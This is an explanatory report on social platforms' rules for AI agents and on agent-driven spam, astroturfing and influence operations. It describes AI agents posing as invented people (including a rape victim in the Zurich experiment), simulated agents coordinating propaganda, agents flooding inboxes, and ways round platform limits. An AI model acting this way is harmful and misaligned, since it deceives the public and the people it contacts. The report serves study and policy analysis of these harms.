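According to X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, "sending automated replies to posts based on keyword searches alone is not permitted". If the bakery's agent searches for "best bread in town" and recommends the rye loaf to everyone who used the phrase, it breaks this rule even if it is labelled. The agent may answer people who have shown that they want an answer, for instance by replying to one of the bakery's posts, but following the account is not enough. It may send only one reply per interaction and must stop when asked.

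The same rule applies to private messages, so the bakery's agent may not automatically send a welcome to each new follower. It also may not approach a customer who complained publicly about the bread but did not address the bakery.

Replies written by AI also need "prior written and explicit approval from X". An operator without that approval is in breach "even if the content itself is helpful", according to the *Developer Guidelines*. Brands that run automatic reply campaigns need approval whether or not they use AI.

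X also prohibits automated likes and bulk following. In May 2026 its guidelines still read "Automated likes are banned. No exceptions." X has since reworded this to require that the user directly initiate each like, which allows an app to offer a like button. An agent still may not follow an instruction such as "like whatever the local cafés post", because the rule prohibits automated liking by keyword, hashtag, user or schedule.

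### The February 2026 limit

X began enforcing part of this policy through its API on 23 February 2026. As the technology writer Cubbins reports, software can now send a reply through the API only if the author of the original post has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. The limit covers the free, basic, professional and pay-per-use plans. It doesn't apply to enterprise customers, "public utility" apps or automated posts that aren't replies. X's technical documentation page *Create or Edit Post* also restricts quoting posts to the enterprise plan, which closes an obvious way round the limit. The same page describes a field that marks a post as a paid partnership, so an operator can't easily claim that its agent had no way to disclose advertising.

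The barrier depends on how a reply is sent, regardless of who wrote it. If the baker reads and corrects each of her agent's replies and then sends them through a cheap API plan, X will still block those to people who never mentioned or quoted the bakery. An agent that types replies into the website's text box, as a person would, avoids the barrier. X forbids that method and threatens permanent suspension, but it has to detect the violation first. The limit therefore works automatically only against small operators who use the official route.

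### The removal of 42,000 accounts

In July 2026, X announced that it had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, said that "using AI to programmatically engage with users without a human in the loop" ran counter to the company's mission of providing "an authentic pulse on humanity" (*X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, The News International, 25 July 2026).

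Bier later said that most of the accounts had been posting "thought-leadership slop" about AI. According to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, he said the owners wanted to build an audience and then get paid by AI companies to promote their products. He also said that 99.99 percent of spam on X has an economic motive, though he surely didn't mean the number literally. The motive he described is ordinary for an influencer, and what the owners did differs from Kyle Law's career on LinkedIn mainly in scale.

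The company's posts also give some idea of how hard it is to block spammers. Bier described one who changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. Others generated their replies with Grok, the AI model offered on X, until X blocked that too. He put the company's response time at 12 to 18 hours. One user said X had wrongly flagged his account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after he asked for a review. X gave no error rate for the 42,000, so people outside the company can't tell how many accounts were wrongly flagged.

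Bier had sounded less confident in April, when he said that no existing technology could fix the spam replies that plague cryptocurrency accounts. *80% of Crypto Is Bots* (Okoth, 2026) also reports that X had purged 1.7 million bots, about forty times the number in the July announcement. In August Bier left the product job to become an adviser, according to Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (2026). The written rules bind every developer, whereas his remarks about humans in the loop only explained one purge.

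### What a bait account on X attracted

The best independent evidence on enforcement comes from *TBTrackerX*, a study by Akhtar, Masood and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. The researchers looked for "trigger bots", automated accounts that reply to posts containing a particular word. They created an ordinary-looking X account and published short posts throughout March 2024, such as "I need help with my metamask account" (MetaMask is a cryptocurrency wallet). Each post contained one of ten trigger words. The researchers never answered anyone. Twelve hours after each post, their program collected the replies, the repliers' profiles and up to 100 of each account's latest replies to other people.

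The bait drew 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts, which had also replied to more than 84,000 other users. The researchers sorted them by the trigger that had attracted them:

| What the accounts offered | Accounts | Suspended by December 2024 | Not suspended, deleted or renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake technical support | 1,201 | 67% | 29% |
| Illicit products, such as drugs and pirated television | 724 | 57% | 25% |
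| Fake gifts and romance | 504 | 65% | 23% |
| Apparently honest services, such as logo design | 247 | 13% | 79% |

X had caught most of the scammers within nine months, but 640 malicious accounts, about a quarter, were still up. Most of those had stopped posting by August 2024, and many fake-support accounts had lost the fake followers that once made them look respectable. An abandoned account does little harm, though its owner could revive or sell it.

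The last row of the table is more relevant to brands. X's current ban on unsolicited automated replies makes no exception for honest offers, yet nearly four in five of the accounts with honest offers survived. Some of them probably belonged to freelancers who typed their own replies, so this doesn't prove that X ignored its rules, but it suggests that enforcement depended more on fraud than on automation. A bakery whose agent sends unsolicited replies to strangers might go unnoticed for a long time.

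The researchers found that 83 percent of the fake-support accounts' replies came from X's Android app and almost all the rest from its iPhone app. Scripts can operate phones or imitate them, and the February 2026 API limit would probably not have stopped accounts run this way.

It is less clear how many of these accounts used language models. Two detection programs flagged at least 70 percent of the accounts in every group except the fake-gift accounts, whose replies were often as short as "DM me". But OpenAI built those detectors to recognise text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and half of the fake-support replies followed a template with an email address in brackets. Many of the accounts may have been old-fashioned scripts that used a paraphrasing tool. The study also used a single bait account and predates X's stricter rules, so it can't show how well X enforces them now.

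Repeating the experiment would require care because X's *Developer Policy* forbids developers who used its API or content to publish findings about rule-breaking on X without the company's written permission. Researchers with access under the EU's Digital Services Act should contact X separately. Akhtar and colleagues state that they complied with X's terms. But because X can block research into its own enforcement, it will find it hard to convince outsiders with figures like the 42,000.

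### Reddit's name tags

Reddit lets developers register permitted bots, whose accounts then carry an [App] label. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced this approach on 25 March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Social Media Today quotes him as saying that anyone who sees the label knows "you're interacting with a machine, not a person". Reddit already labelled some content from apps, and labels began to appear on profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

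If an unlabelled account behaves like a machine, for example by posting too fast, Reddit may ask it to confirm that a person is behind it. Huffman mentioned web agents, which use the site through a browser, as a possible reason for a check. Accounts that fail may face restrictions. Reddit promises that these checks will be rare. According to Biometric Update, which quotes the announcement, they are meant to confirm that an account has a human owner without revealing who that is.

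Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit's checks would start with Face ID and passkeys (login credentials unlocked on a device, often with a fingerprint). Reddit was also considering World ID, a service that scans people's faces and eyes to establish that each is a distinct human. Reddit would use government identity documents only where the law requires them, as in Britain and Australia.

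A passkey shows that someone was present when Reddit asked for it, but not who writes the posts. The owner of an automated account can touch the sensor and then hand the account back to the agent. PPC Land (2026) points out that a passkey also can't show whether the same person has unlocked fifty accounts.

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, often before anyone sees what they post. That daily average is more than twice X's July total, but X's figure covers a sweep for one technique, while Reddit's covers all kinds of spam. Reddit had been removing accounts on this scale for some time before its new policy, though PPC Land first presented the removals as part of that policy and then corrected itself. We can't tell from the count how well Reddit is controlling bots without knowing how many it misses.

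Reddit has deliberately left AI-written text alone if a human account posts it. Huffman called such writing "annoying" but said it is part of how people will communicate. Under Reddit's sitewide policy, the baker can therefore have her agent draft every comment and paste them in herself without being labelled, although individual communities can ban AI text. However, a moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a script for repetitive chores might get an [App] label.

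Users worried that the checks would catch the wrong people. *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026) shows that humans on Reddit also post in repetitive, bot-like ways for their own reasons, so repetition is poor evidence of automation. Reddit also plans to treat comments that call someone a bot as a signal, which a group could exploit by jointly accusing a person whose opinions it dislikes. The council employee who criticises her mayor would be an obvious target, though a passkey would at least let her answer the accusation without giving her name.

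### Other platforms

LinkedIn is the most restrictive of the large platforms. Its user agreement requires every personal profile to belong to a real person and bans bots and other unauthorised automation for posting, commenting, liking and messaging. Kyle Law's profile broke the real-person rule regardless of how the agent behaved. A company can still connect approved publishing software to its company page.

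Meta takes a similar view of personal Facebook accounts, but it lets businesses automate far more. An approved app can publish to a company's Facebook page or professional Instagram account, answer comments there and reply to private messages. Businesses can generally reply freely for 24 hours after a customer writes to them, and after that Meta restricts what they may send.

The most developed rules on TikTok and YouTube concern content. Both platforms require creators to label realistic AI-generated scenes and people, and prohibit artificial engagement such as automated views or likes. Viewers cannot tell from a label on a synthetic video whether an agent runs the channel.

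Bluesky asks bots to label themselves and to like, repost or reply only when a user has tagged them. Mastodon consists of thousands of independently run servers that exchange posts. Its software lets users mark an account as automated, but each server's administrators decide whether to admit bots and what they may do.

| Platform | Posting | Replying | Private messages | Several accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
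| X | Yes, with a label and a named operator | Only if invited; AI replies need X's approval | Only if invited | Yes, if their purposes don't overlap |
| Reddit | Registered bots, with an [App] label | Same, subject to each community's rules | No spam | Yes, but not to manipulate votes or evade bans |
| LinkedIn | Company pages, through approved tools | No unauthorised bots | No unauthorised bots | One profile per real person |
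| Facebook and Instagram | Business accounts, through approved apps | To comments on the business's own posts | Mostly after the customer writes first | One personal Facebook account; several business pages |
| Bluesky | Yes, with a label | Only to users who tag the bot | Depends on the recipient's settings | Yes, but not for spam or to evade bans |

Rules against accounts that secretly work together apply on top of these.

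### iLands and the unrequested email

In September 2026 a start-up called iLands showed how much unsolicited contact agents can produce when nobody enforces such rules. People use iLands to set up AI agents that look for paid work online, and the agents' earnings can pay for their tokens, the units of text for which model companies charge. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes emails offering journalists, lawyers and academics services that few of them would want. One agent offered to check an article's facts for $20. Another claimed to watch exposed surveillance cameras and offered to describe what it saw, and a third offered to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is.

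The pitches were often well researched. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes one that the writer Ernie Smith received from an agent named Leo Ashford. The agent corrected a legend about the origin of the "404" error that Smith repeats on his site, then offered to do this kind of research for him. Smith, a freelancer who does that work himself, received over a dozen such offers in three days, mostly for around $25. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, estimated that he got 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research on AI consciousness and related subjects, and most asked for money in some way.

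Leo Ashford and other agents openly introduced themselves as AI. Smith was no less annoyed, since labeling messages doesn't reduce their number. The personal touch made the emails worse in one respect, because recipients had to read further to recognize them as spam.

The founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo on X. He said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but accepted that this did not lighten the burden on recipients. Tang may well be right that nobody planned the emails, but iLands had given its agents email and a reason to sell, and many of them evidently picked the same people as promising customers. If forty agents each send Sebo one polite message, he still gets forty messages, so a limit on each agent would not have helped him. The platform has to count the messages each recipient gets from all its agents.

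iLands added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed covers either a single email or everything from iLands. Tang said that the company was still reviewing limits on sending rates, duplicate approaches from different agents and ways to stop contact altogether. US law already requires a working opt-out in commercial email, so the link was less a concession than a late repair. X's rule would have prevented the problem earlier, since the agents would have needed an invitation before the first message.

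In the same week, volunteers who run Mastodon servers, with none of X's staff or software, were fighting a wave of automated sign-ups connected to the name "BoomProtocolProbe". IFTAS's *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026), a page kept by a non-profit that supports such volunteers, reports that the sender changed approach several times within days and quickly overcame each defence. One administrator rejected dozens of accounts by hand, then set up a filter that blocked 59 more attempts in about eight hours. IFTAS does not connect the sign-ups to iLands or establish that AI agents made them.

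### A human in the loop, or a label?

Bier's phrase suggests that X would accept an AI-written reply if a person had checked it. X's written rules don't quite provide for that. They depend on whether the recipient invited the reply and whether X approved the bot, not on whether the operator read the text. A person who approves sixty replies with one click may count as being in the loop, but the strangers who receive those replies still haven't invited them.

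Reddit's policy deals mainly with deception. Readers learn from a label that they are talking to a machine and can decide whether to continue. Useful bots can still operate, and honest developers have little extra work, but the label doesn't name the business that benefits. The policy also leaves it to spam rules and volunteer moderators to limit how much bots contact people.

X's rule that bots may reply only when invited protects strangers better than a label does, because it applies however honest and well written the reply is. Without an exception, though, it would also ban a labelled version of Lamo and Calo's harmless *Star Wars* bot, or a bot that warned people they were about to fall for a scam. Still, an individual can ignore one eccentric bot more easily than forty sales bots, and people can tag a bot they find useful. Bluesky requires both the label and the invitation, which seems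 better for brand accounts than either alone. X also requires its own approval, which is harder to defend because it lets the company judge its competitors' products.

### The platforms' own AI accounts

Critics say that platforms ban other people's AI accounts while promoting their own. The best-known example is Meta, where an executive told the Financial Times in late 2024 that the company expected AI characters to exist on its services much as accounts do, with biographies and profile pictures. Users then found AI profiles that Meta had created in 2023. One of these, Liv, was presented as a Black queer mother of two, and its replies to a Washington Post columnist included the claim that no Black people had helped create it. A language model's account of its own origins is poor evidence, but the exchange spread widely. Meta deleted the profiles in January 2025, citing a bug that prevented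 people from blocking them.

Meta had labelled these accounts as AI that it managed, so nobody could fairly accuse it of hiding what they were. But people objected to a company inventing a minority parent's life to keep users talking, and labelling the accounts does not fix that. LinkedIn looked inconsistent in another way, because it banned Kyle Law's account only after its staff had hosted the agent.

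X is open to the same charge because of its timing. Within weeks of the July purge, it launched a tool for brands to build automated response agents (Hutchinson, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*, 2026). It then offered free API credits to people who tried Grok Bot, an agent from its sister AI business (Hutchinson, *X offers free API credits for its Grok Bot*, 2026), and in September it started a rewards programme for using the bot (Hutchinson, *X launches Grok Bot rewards program to showcase AI utility*, 2026). X also forbids developers to train AI models on its data, with an exception for Grok.

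These products don't necessarily contradict the ban on uninvited replies. The business agents answer customers who ask for help. In the example in GadgetBond's *Grok Bot now works with X* (2026), a user asks the agent to summarise his bookmarks, which doesn't disturb other users. A platform can also supervise its own agent more closely than third-party agents, and can attach a label that the operator cannot remove, as Weibo does.

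The charge is stronger against the approval system. X's *Automation rules* say where developers can apply for permission to run an AI reply bot but give no criteria for granting it, and the February limit doesn't apply to enterprise customers. A small toolmaker whose application fails can't tell whether X rejected its bot because it was likely to annoy people or only because it was likely to compete with Grok. X could address this suspicion by publishing its criteria and the number of applications it refuses, and by holding Grok Bot to the same limits on replies, likes and follows as other agents.

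## When do several automated accounts become astroturfing?

A company can have honest reasons to run several accounts. A coffee grinder maker that sells in twelve cities might give each city a page with its own events and opening hours, and have one AI agent write for all twelve. The same agent could just as easily pose as twelve invented customers, which would be dishonest even though the number of accounts and the automation are the same.

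Astroturfing misleads readers about how many people hold an opinion. Someone who sees posts from five neighbours praising a grinder trusts them more than a post from one, because five people are unlikely to share a motive for exaggerating. If one agent wrote all five posts for the seller, the reader has seen only the seller's opinion.

### A test for groups of accounts

Three questions settle most cases:

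- Do the accounts present themselves as independent of one another?
- Do they hide the sponsor from the people who read them?
- Do they vouch for one another, by liking, reposting or agreeing with each other's posts, or by making the same claim in the same place?

A group that does all three is astroturfing. No statute states the test in this form, but it describes what people usually object to when they use the word.

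The grinder company's regional pages are clearly not astroturfing if they carry its name. When the Leeds page reposts the Bristol page, readers can tell that both belong to the same company. The pages become astroturfing if the agent calls them "Leeds Coffee Lovers" and "Bristol Home Baristas", gives each a local persona and has both pretend to discover the same grinder in the same week.

Staff accounts are harder to classify. Suppose forty employees let the company's agent post from their personal accounts. Some of them may love the grinder, and if every post names the employer, readers can discount the praise. But if employees don't read the posts before the agent publishes them, readers will still count forty opinions where there may be only one. The accounts are meaningfully independent only if each employee can change or refuse a post. If the posts go out unread and also leave out the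 employer, the group is astroturfing, even though every account belongs to a real person.

A fake customer account is deceptive even on its own, and advertising law already bans testimonials from invented customers. If a bakery's campaign invents a neighbour named Marta who says she buys the rye loaf, the campaign becomes astroturfing when a second invented neighbour replies that he buys it too.

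| Accounts | Independent in appearance? | Sponsor hidden? | Vouch for one another? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional pages under the brand's name | No | No | Sometimes | Ordinary marketing |
| Staff who name their employer and control their posts | Yes | No | Often | Acceptable |
| Staff who leave out their employer | Yes | Yes | Often | Astroturfing |
| One invented customer | Yes | Yes | No | Deception by a single account |
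| Several invented customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Astroturfing |

Labeling accounts as bots doesn't prevent astroturfing unless the label also names the sponsor. Five accounts could each be labeled as automated and still appear to be run by five unrelated people who like the same grinder.

Organised support from real people is different. A cycling group might ask 5,000 members to post about a new road and suggest some wording. The posts will look alike, but the members exist and have chosen to take part, so the public isn't misled about how many people care. It would be worse if a bicycle manufacturer secretly paid for the campaign, because readers would know who was speaking but not who had arranged it.

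The test does not depend on the operator's intentions. This matters for agents because an operator may give ten accounts the same goal without planning for them to support each other.

### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Platforms rarely use the word astroturfing in their rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its nearest equivalent coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a term other companies have adopted. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) defines it as networks of accounts and pages "working together to mislead people using false identities". Meta judges the behaviour regardless of the content, so a network can break the rule while posting only accurate statements. The same rule applies to foreign and domestic networks.

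Meta's definition is narrower than the ordinary idea of astroturfing in one respect, because it depends on false identities. Forty real employees who don't disclose their employer would probably fall outside it. The definition may also not be meant for brands. A glossary on Meta's transparency site describes coordinated inauthentic behaviour as an effort "to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal", and a fake fan club for a coffee grinder hardly fits that description.

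In practice, Meta often deals with money-making networks under other rules. Its 2026 report places a network of fake animal-rescue charities in the chapter on fraud, although the accounts coordinated closely and sometimes showed the same animals. A brand that runs accounts for invented customers could lose them under the rules on spam, fraud or fake profiles, and the choice of rule would make little difference to the brand.

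Since it began publishing these cases, Meta has removed hundreds of networks that originated in 81 countries. It traced 53 to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. These counts depend on what Meta looked for and could attribute, so a country with more skilful operators might rank lower.

When a platform announces a takedown, outsiders have trouble checking whether it named the right culprit, and fewer can do so in the United States now that they have less help. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) discusses X's removal of a network of Chinese bots alongside the US government's decision to dismantle much of its own work against disinformation, including a State Department centre that tracked foreign propaganda. DiResta has a stake in the argument because she helped run a research partnership that studied election rumours in 2020.

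Focusing on behaviour helps detect astroturfing when agents write the posts. Agents can vary the wording, but the accounts still have to be active at the right time and support the right posts, which leaves a pattern.

### Coordination in the University of Southern California simulation

A simulation by Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), described in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, gives some idea of how that pattern arises when nobody directs each step. They built an imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign operators, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's views and half against them.

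Each simulation lasted 50 rounds. In every round the agents received a feed of recommended posts, and could then write, comment, re-share or follow. The researchers ran the whole thing three times at each of three levels of coordination:

- **Common goal.** The operators knew the objective but not who else was working towards it.
- **Known teammates.** They also received the names of the other nine.
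- **Joint planning.** Every five rounds they reviewed figures on their recent performance, and each proposed three ideas. A separate agent combined the proposals into a ranked list of five strategies, which all ten then followed.

| Average result | Common goal | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to fellow operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to fellow operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
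| Similarity of operators' posts, where 1 is identical | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Knowing their teammates' names led the operators to support each other about as much as regular planning meetings did. They re-shared one another's posts, answered each other more warmly and copied messages that had already done well. In the planning meetings, the agents agreed on tactics also seen in human campaigns, such as boosting successful posts and repeating shared phrases. One agent's stated reason for re-sharing a post was that several teammates had engaged with it and another re-share might widen its audience. A stated reason is only generated text, but the counts of the agents' actions are consistent with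 this one.

Orlando and colleagues stress that this happened without human guidance or explicit rules for coordinating. But their appendix describes the prompt for the second level as adding "explicit instructions for coordination" to the list of names. If so, some of the increase between the first and second columns may come from agents following those instructions.

The first column is arguably more striking, because those operators had no list of teammates. Each could choose from 49 other agents, nine of them fellow operators, so random choices would have sent about 18 percent of re-shares to the group. The actual figure was 82 percent. The shared hashtag presumably made the operators easy to find, and it was natural for them to re-share posts that served their goal. If a company gave ten accounts the goal "make people love our grinder", they could end up promoting one another in much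 the same way.

The simulation is much weaker evidence about audiences. More than 80 percent of the sympathetic simulated users adopted the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts, but they were copies of the same language model as the operators. Nothing outside the platform, such as friends or television, could influence them, and the program made them act on posts that a person might scroll past. The operators also made up a fifth of the population, a far larger share than any campaign could expect on a real platform. Even under these conditions, better coordination increased re-shares but not comments or the variety of the audience.

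Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that they used one model and one hashtag, and that three runs per level are too few to detect small differences. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that they later expanded the simulation to 500 agents and found consistent results. The larger run addresses the concern that ten operators in a tiny network can hardly avoid one another, but the audience was still simulated.

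Ballon quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying that automated campaigns of this kind are "already technically possible", and the study supports this claim. He and his colleagues suggest that platforms look for accounts that share the same material and quickly reinforce each other despite having no obvious connection. Luceri also notes that platforms might hesitate because removing bots lowers the number of active users they can report.

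### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments on unsuspecting users of r/changemyview, a Reddit community with nearly four million members. Members post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. The community's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

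From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. They compared three kinds of comment. A generic version responded only to the post. A personalised version also used a second model's guesses about the post author's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on that person's earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas.

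The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported success rates of 18 percent for the personalised comments, 17 percent for the generic ones and 9 percent for those in the community's own style, compared with about 3 percent for human commenters. It also reported that no user had raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments.

These figures need some care because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters, and many of the humans presumably put little effort into their replies. The members had also come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, so someone who sees the same comment under a holiday photograph may be much less open to it. The small gap between the personalised and generic versions suggests that profiling people added little.

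Many comments relied on false personas. In separate comments, the agent posed as a rape victim, a counsellor who worked with abuse survivors, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A stranger's account of being raped is harder to challenge than a statistic, because readers can't easily check it and questioning it can be unkind. The researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful, but this human review did not stop the agent from posing as a victim.

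The community's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and made it public in April 2025. They complained of psychological manipulation and asked the university to block publication. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on material from the same forum without posting anything there. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

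The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Afterwards the university said it had formally warned the project's leader and that the committee would review such studies more strictly. It also said the researchers had decided not to publish. Within weeks, Reddit's chief executive promised new checks to keep the site human. This was an early step towards the name tags and verification that Reddit introduced in 2026.

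By the test above, the experiment was large-scale deception but probably not astroturfing. The accounts posed as independent people and hid the university's involvement. But the researchers did not design them to back each other up, because they wanted to measure the effect of single comments. A commercial operator would not have that reason to stop its accounts from supporting each other.

### Doublespeed's phone farm

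Doublespeed, an American start-up, sells large groups of AI-generated influencers to advertisers. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed it through a programme for start-ups. The company ran a phone farm, a large collection of real smartphones that software operates remotely, and advertised its service with the slogan "never pay a human again".

404 Media reported in December 2025 that a hacker had gained access to Doublespeed's system and could control more than 1,100 phones. The hacker shared a list of over 400 TikTok accounts, about half of which were actively promoting products. Most of them did not disclose that their posts were adverts. The products included language apps, dating apps, supplements and a massage roller, which an invented woman repeatedly recommended in videos.

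These accounts hid their sponsors and looked like separate people, but it is less clear that they vouched for one another. If fifty of them promoted fifty different products, each was a hidden advert of the kind that Ershov and colleagues counted on Twitter. If ten recommended the same massage roller, viewers could take them for ten satisfied customers, even if the accounts never liked one another's posts. Doublespeed's clients could buy either arrangement, and a viewer could not tell which one they had bought.

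The leak also doesn't show how much the software did on its own. A system that generates videos and posts them on schedule may depend on employees to choose the product, the face and the script. Doublespeed is therefore firm evidence of a market for invented people, but weaker evidence that agents manage them without supervision.

### Agent-run campaigns linked to Iran, China and Israel

In September 2026, The New York Times reported stronger claims about autonomy in campaigns linked to Iran, China and two private Israeli companies. According to US officials and security researchers cited in a republished version, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), hundreds of agents had opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated their messages. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, and in most cases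 the operators had removed the safeguards. Officials called the campaigns crude, but said this was one of the first times that such agents had handled every stage of a campaign.

OpenAI can close the account of a propagandist who uses ChatGPT, but a developer can't cut off a propagandist who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. In that case, only the social platforms can intervene.

The Iranian campaign appears to be one that Meta described in August, since the followers, politics and fake American personas match. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts. Their operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta, and shared memes against the Republican Party. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the meme pages.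 The operators also proposed joint content to politicians and news outlets, but nobody accepted.

The Times and Axios reports differ on the main question here, whether agents ran this campaign. Officials, most of them unnamed, told the Times that agents created and ran the profiles. Meta told Axios only that the operators had used AI to make some of the content, and Axios judged the tactics not especially novel. Meta did write in its August report, in general terms, that AI was now part of systems that could produce and distribute material "with minimal human intervention". The officials may know more than Meta chose to publish, but for now their word is the only public evidence that agents ran the campaign.

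The story's details about IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, are also disputed. A US official said its agents had created thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, replied that the company does not run influence campaigns and was testing how others might misuse a model with weak safeguards. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that he said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to raise engagement, with little success.

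Posting on both sides would still have misled voters about how many people were arguing and how angrily, so it doesn't make the accounts harmless, even if it might seem to support the claim that this was research. If Sellek's description is accurate, his company did roughly what the Zurich researchers did, on ordinary social media users who had not agreed to it, in the months before a national election. And if nine in ten of the accounts failed, an operator who buys accounts in bulk gets far fewer working accounts than they paid for.

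### The price of fake engagement

An operator can also buy the appearance of support without creating personas. The best-known test of what this costs is *Social Media Manipulation 2020*, from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga that NATO accredits but does not run. Bay, Dek and colleagues paid 300 euros to sellers of fake engagement and checked what they delivered on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok.

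They received 1,150 comments, 9,690 likes, 3,726 shares and 323,202 views, a total of 337,768 reactions at less than a tenth of a cent each. Views made up 96 percent of the total. Four weeks later, more than 98 percent of all the reactions remained. Platforms seldom remove views, but over 80 percent of the other 14,566 reactions also remained. The researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, and 97 percent of those were still active five days later.

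These figures are six years old. Platforms have since carried out much larger purges, and some of the sellers have surely gone out of business, so the survival rates may be quite different today. The test is still useful because it shows what the cheapest fakery consists of, such as likes from empty accounts. These raise a count, but a hesitant buyer learns nothing from them about how the grinder copes with dark roasts. Comments were the scarcest item in the delivery, and a language model can now produce them at almost no cost.

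### Swarms and the evidence on reach

In January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues warned in *Science* that such campaigns could damage democracy. Their paper, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, describes a swarm as a set of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common aim across platforms. The agents vary their tone and adjust to people's reactions with little human oversight. The researchers see false consensus as the main danger. People take cues from what others seem to believe, so a swarm could spread an opinion by making it look common, even if its arguments were all bad. The researchers add that swarms could harass critics into silence and fill the web with text that later language models would learn from.

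The article is a forecast, and some evidence supports most of it. The California simulation shows agents coordinating, and the Zurich comments show that forum members can fail to notice them. Neither study shows a swarm changing public opinion.

Most of the campaigns that investigators have caught reached hardly anyone. OpenAI bans propagandists from ChatGPT, publishes some of the cases, and grades them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) explains that a 1 means a campaign stayed within one community or platform, while a 6 means it led to a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first such report scored higher than 2. OpenAI found that a typical post from a later Iranian operation, whose accounts posed as Latinos, got 150 to 350 views and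 no likes, shares or comments. It also traced false claims about its own handling of user data and found that most of the posts got little or no engagement.

After this run of failures, OpenAI gave two operations much higher scores in October 2026, a 5 for a Russian one and a 4 for an Iranian one (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). The Russian group had probably controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America under an invented director, Mia Clark. It spread fake audio clips, including one in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company announced that the government would cut off La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny it. The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized news outlets.

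In both successful cases, AI helped a few people maintain a false front and existing institutions supplied the audience, so neither looks much like a swarm. The Russian centre had real employees in Latin America who wrote most of its original material and, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know whom they worked for. The invented journalists succeeded because human editors accepted their articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar front from August, a self-styled community of experts called the International Burke Institute.

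A high score also doesn't mean that many people read the material. The Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions, but the operation received its 4 because independent outlets published them. The scale measures how far a story travels between communities and media, not whether anybody believed it. OpenAI assigns the scores for operations it has disrupted itself.

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) draws the same distinction. AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign propaganda, but it is still unclear whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Much of what AI does for propagandists seems to be office work. In one of DiResta's examples, Iranian propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

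The doubts are sharper because AI persuades well in experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a UK AI Security Institute study of nearly 20,000 conversations, in which AI models moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. He finds no sign of a comparable effect outside such studies. One likely reason is that participants in an experiment have agreed to a conversation and members of r/changemyview have asked for an argument, whereas a fake account on Instagram first has to get someone's attention.

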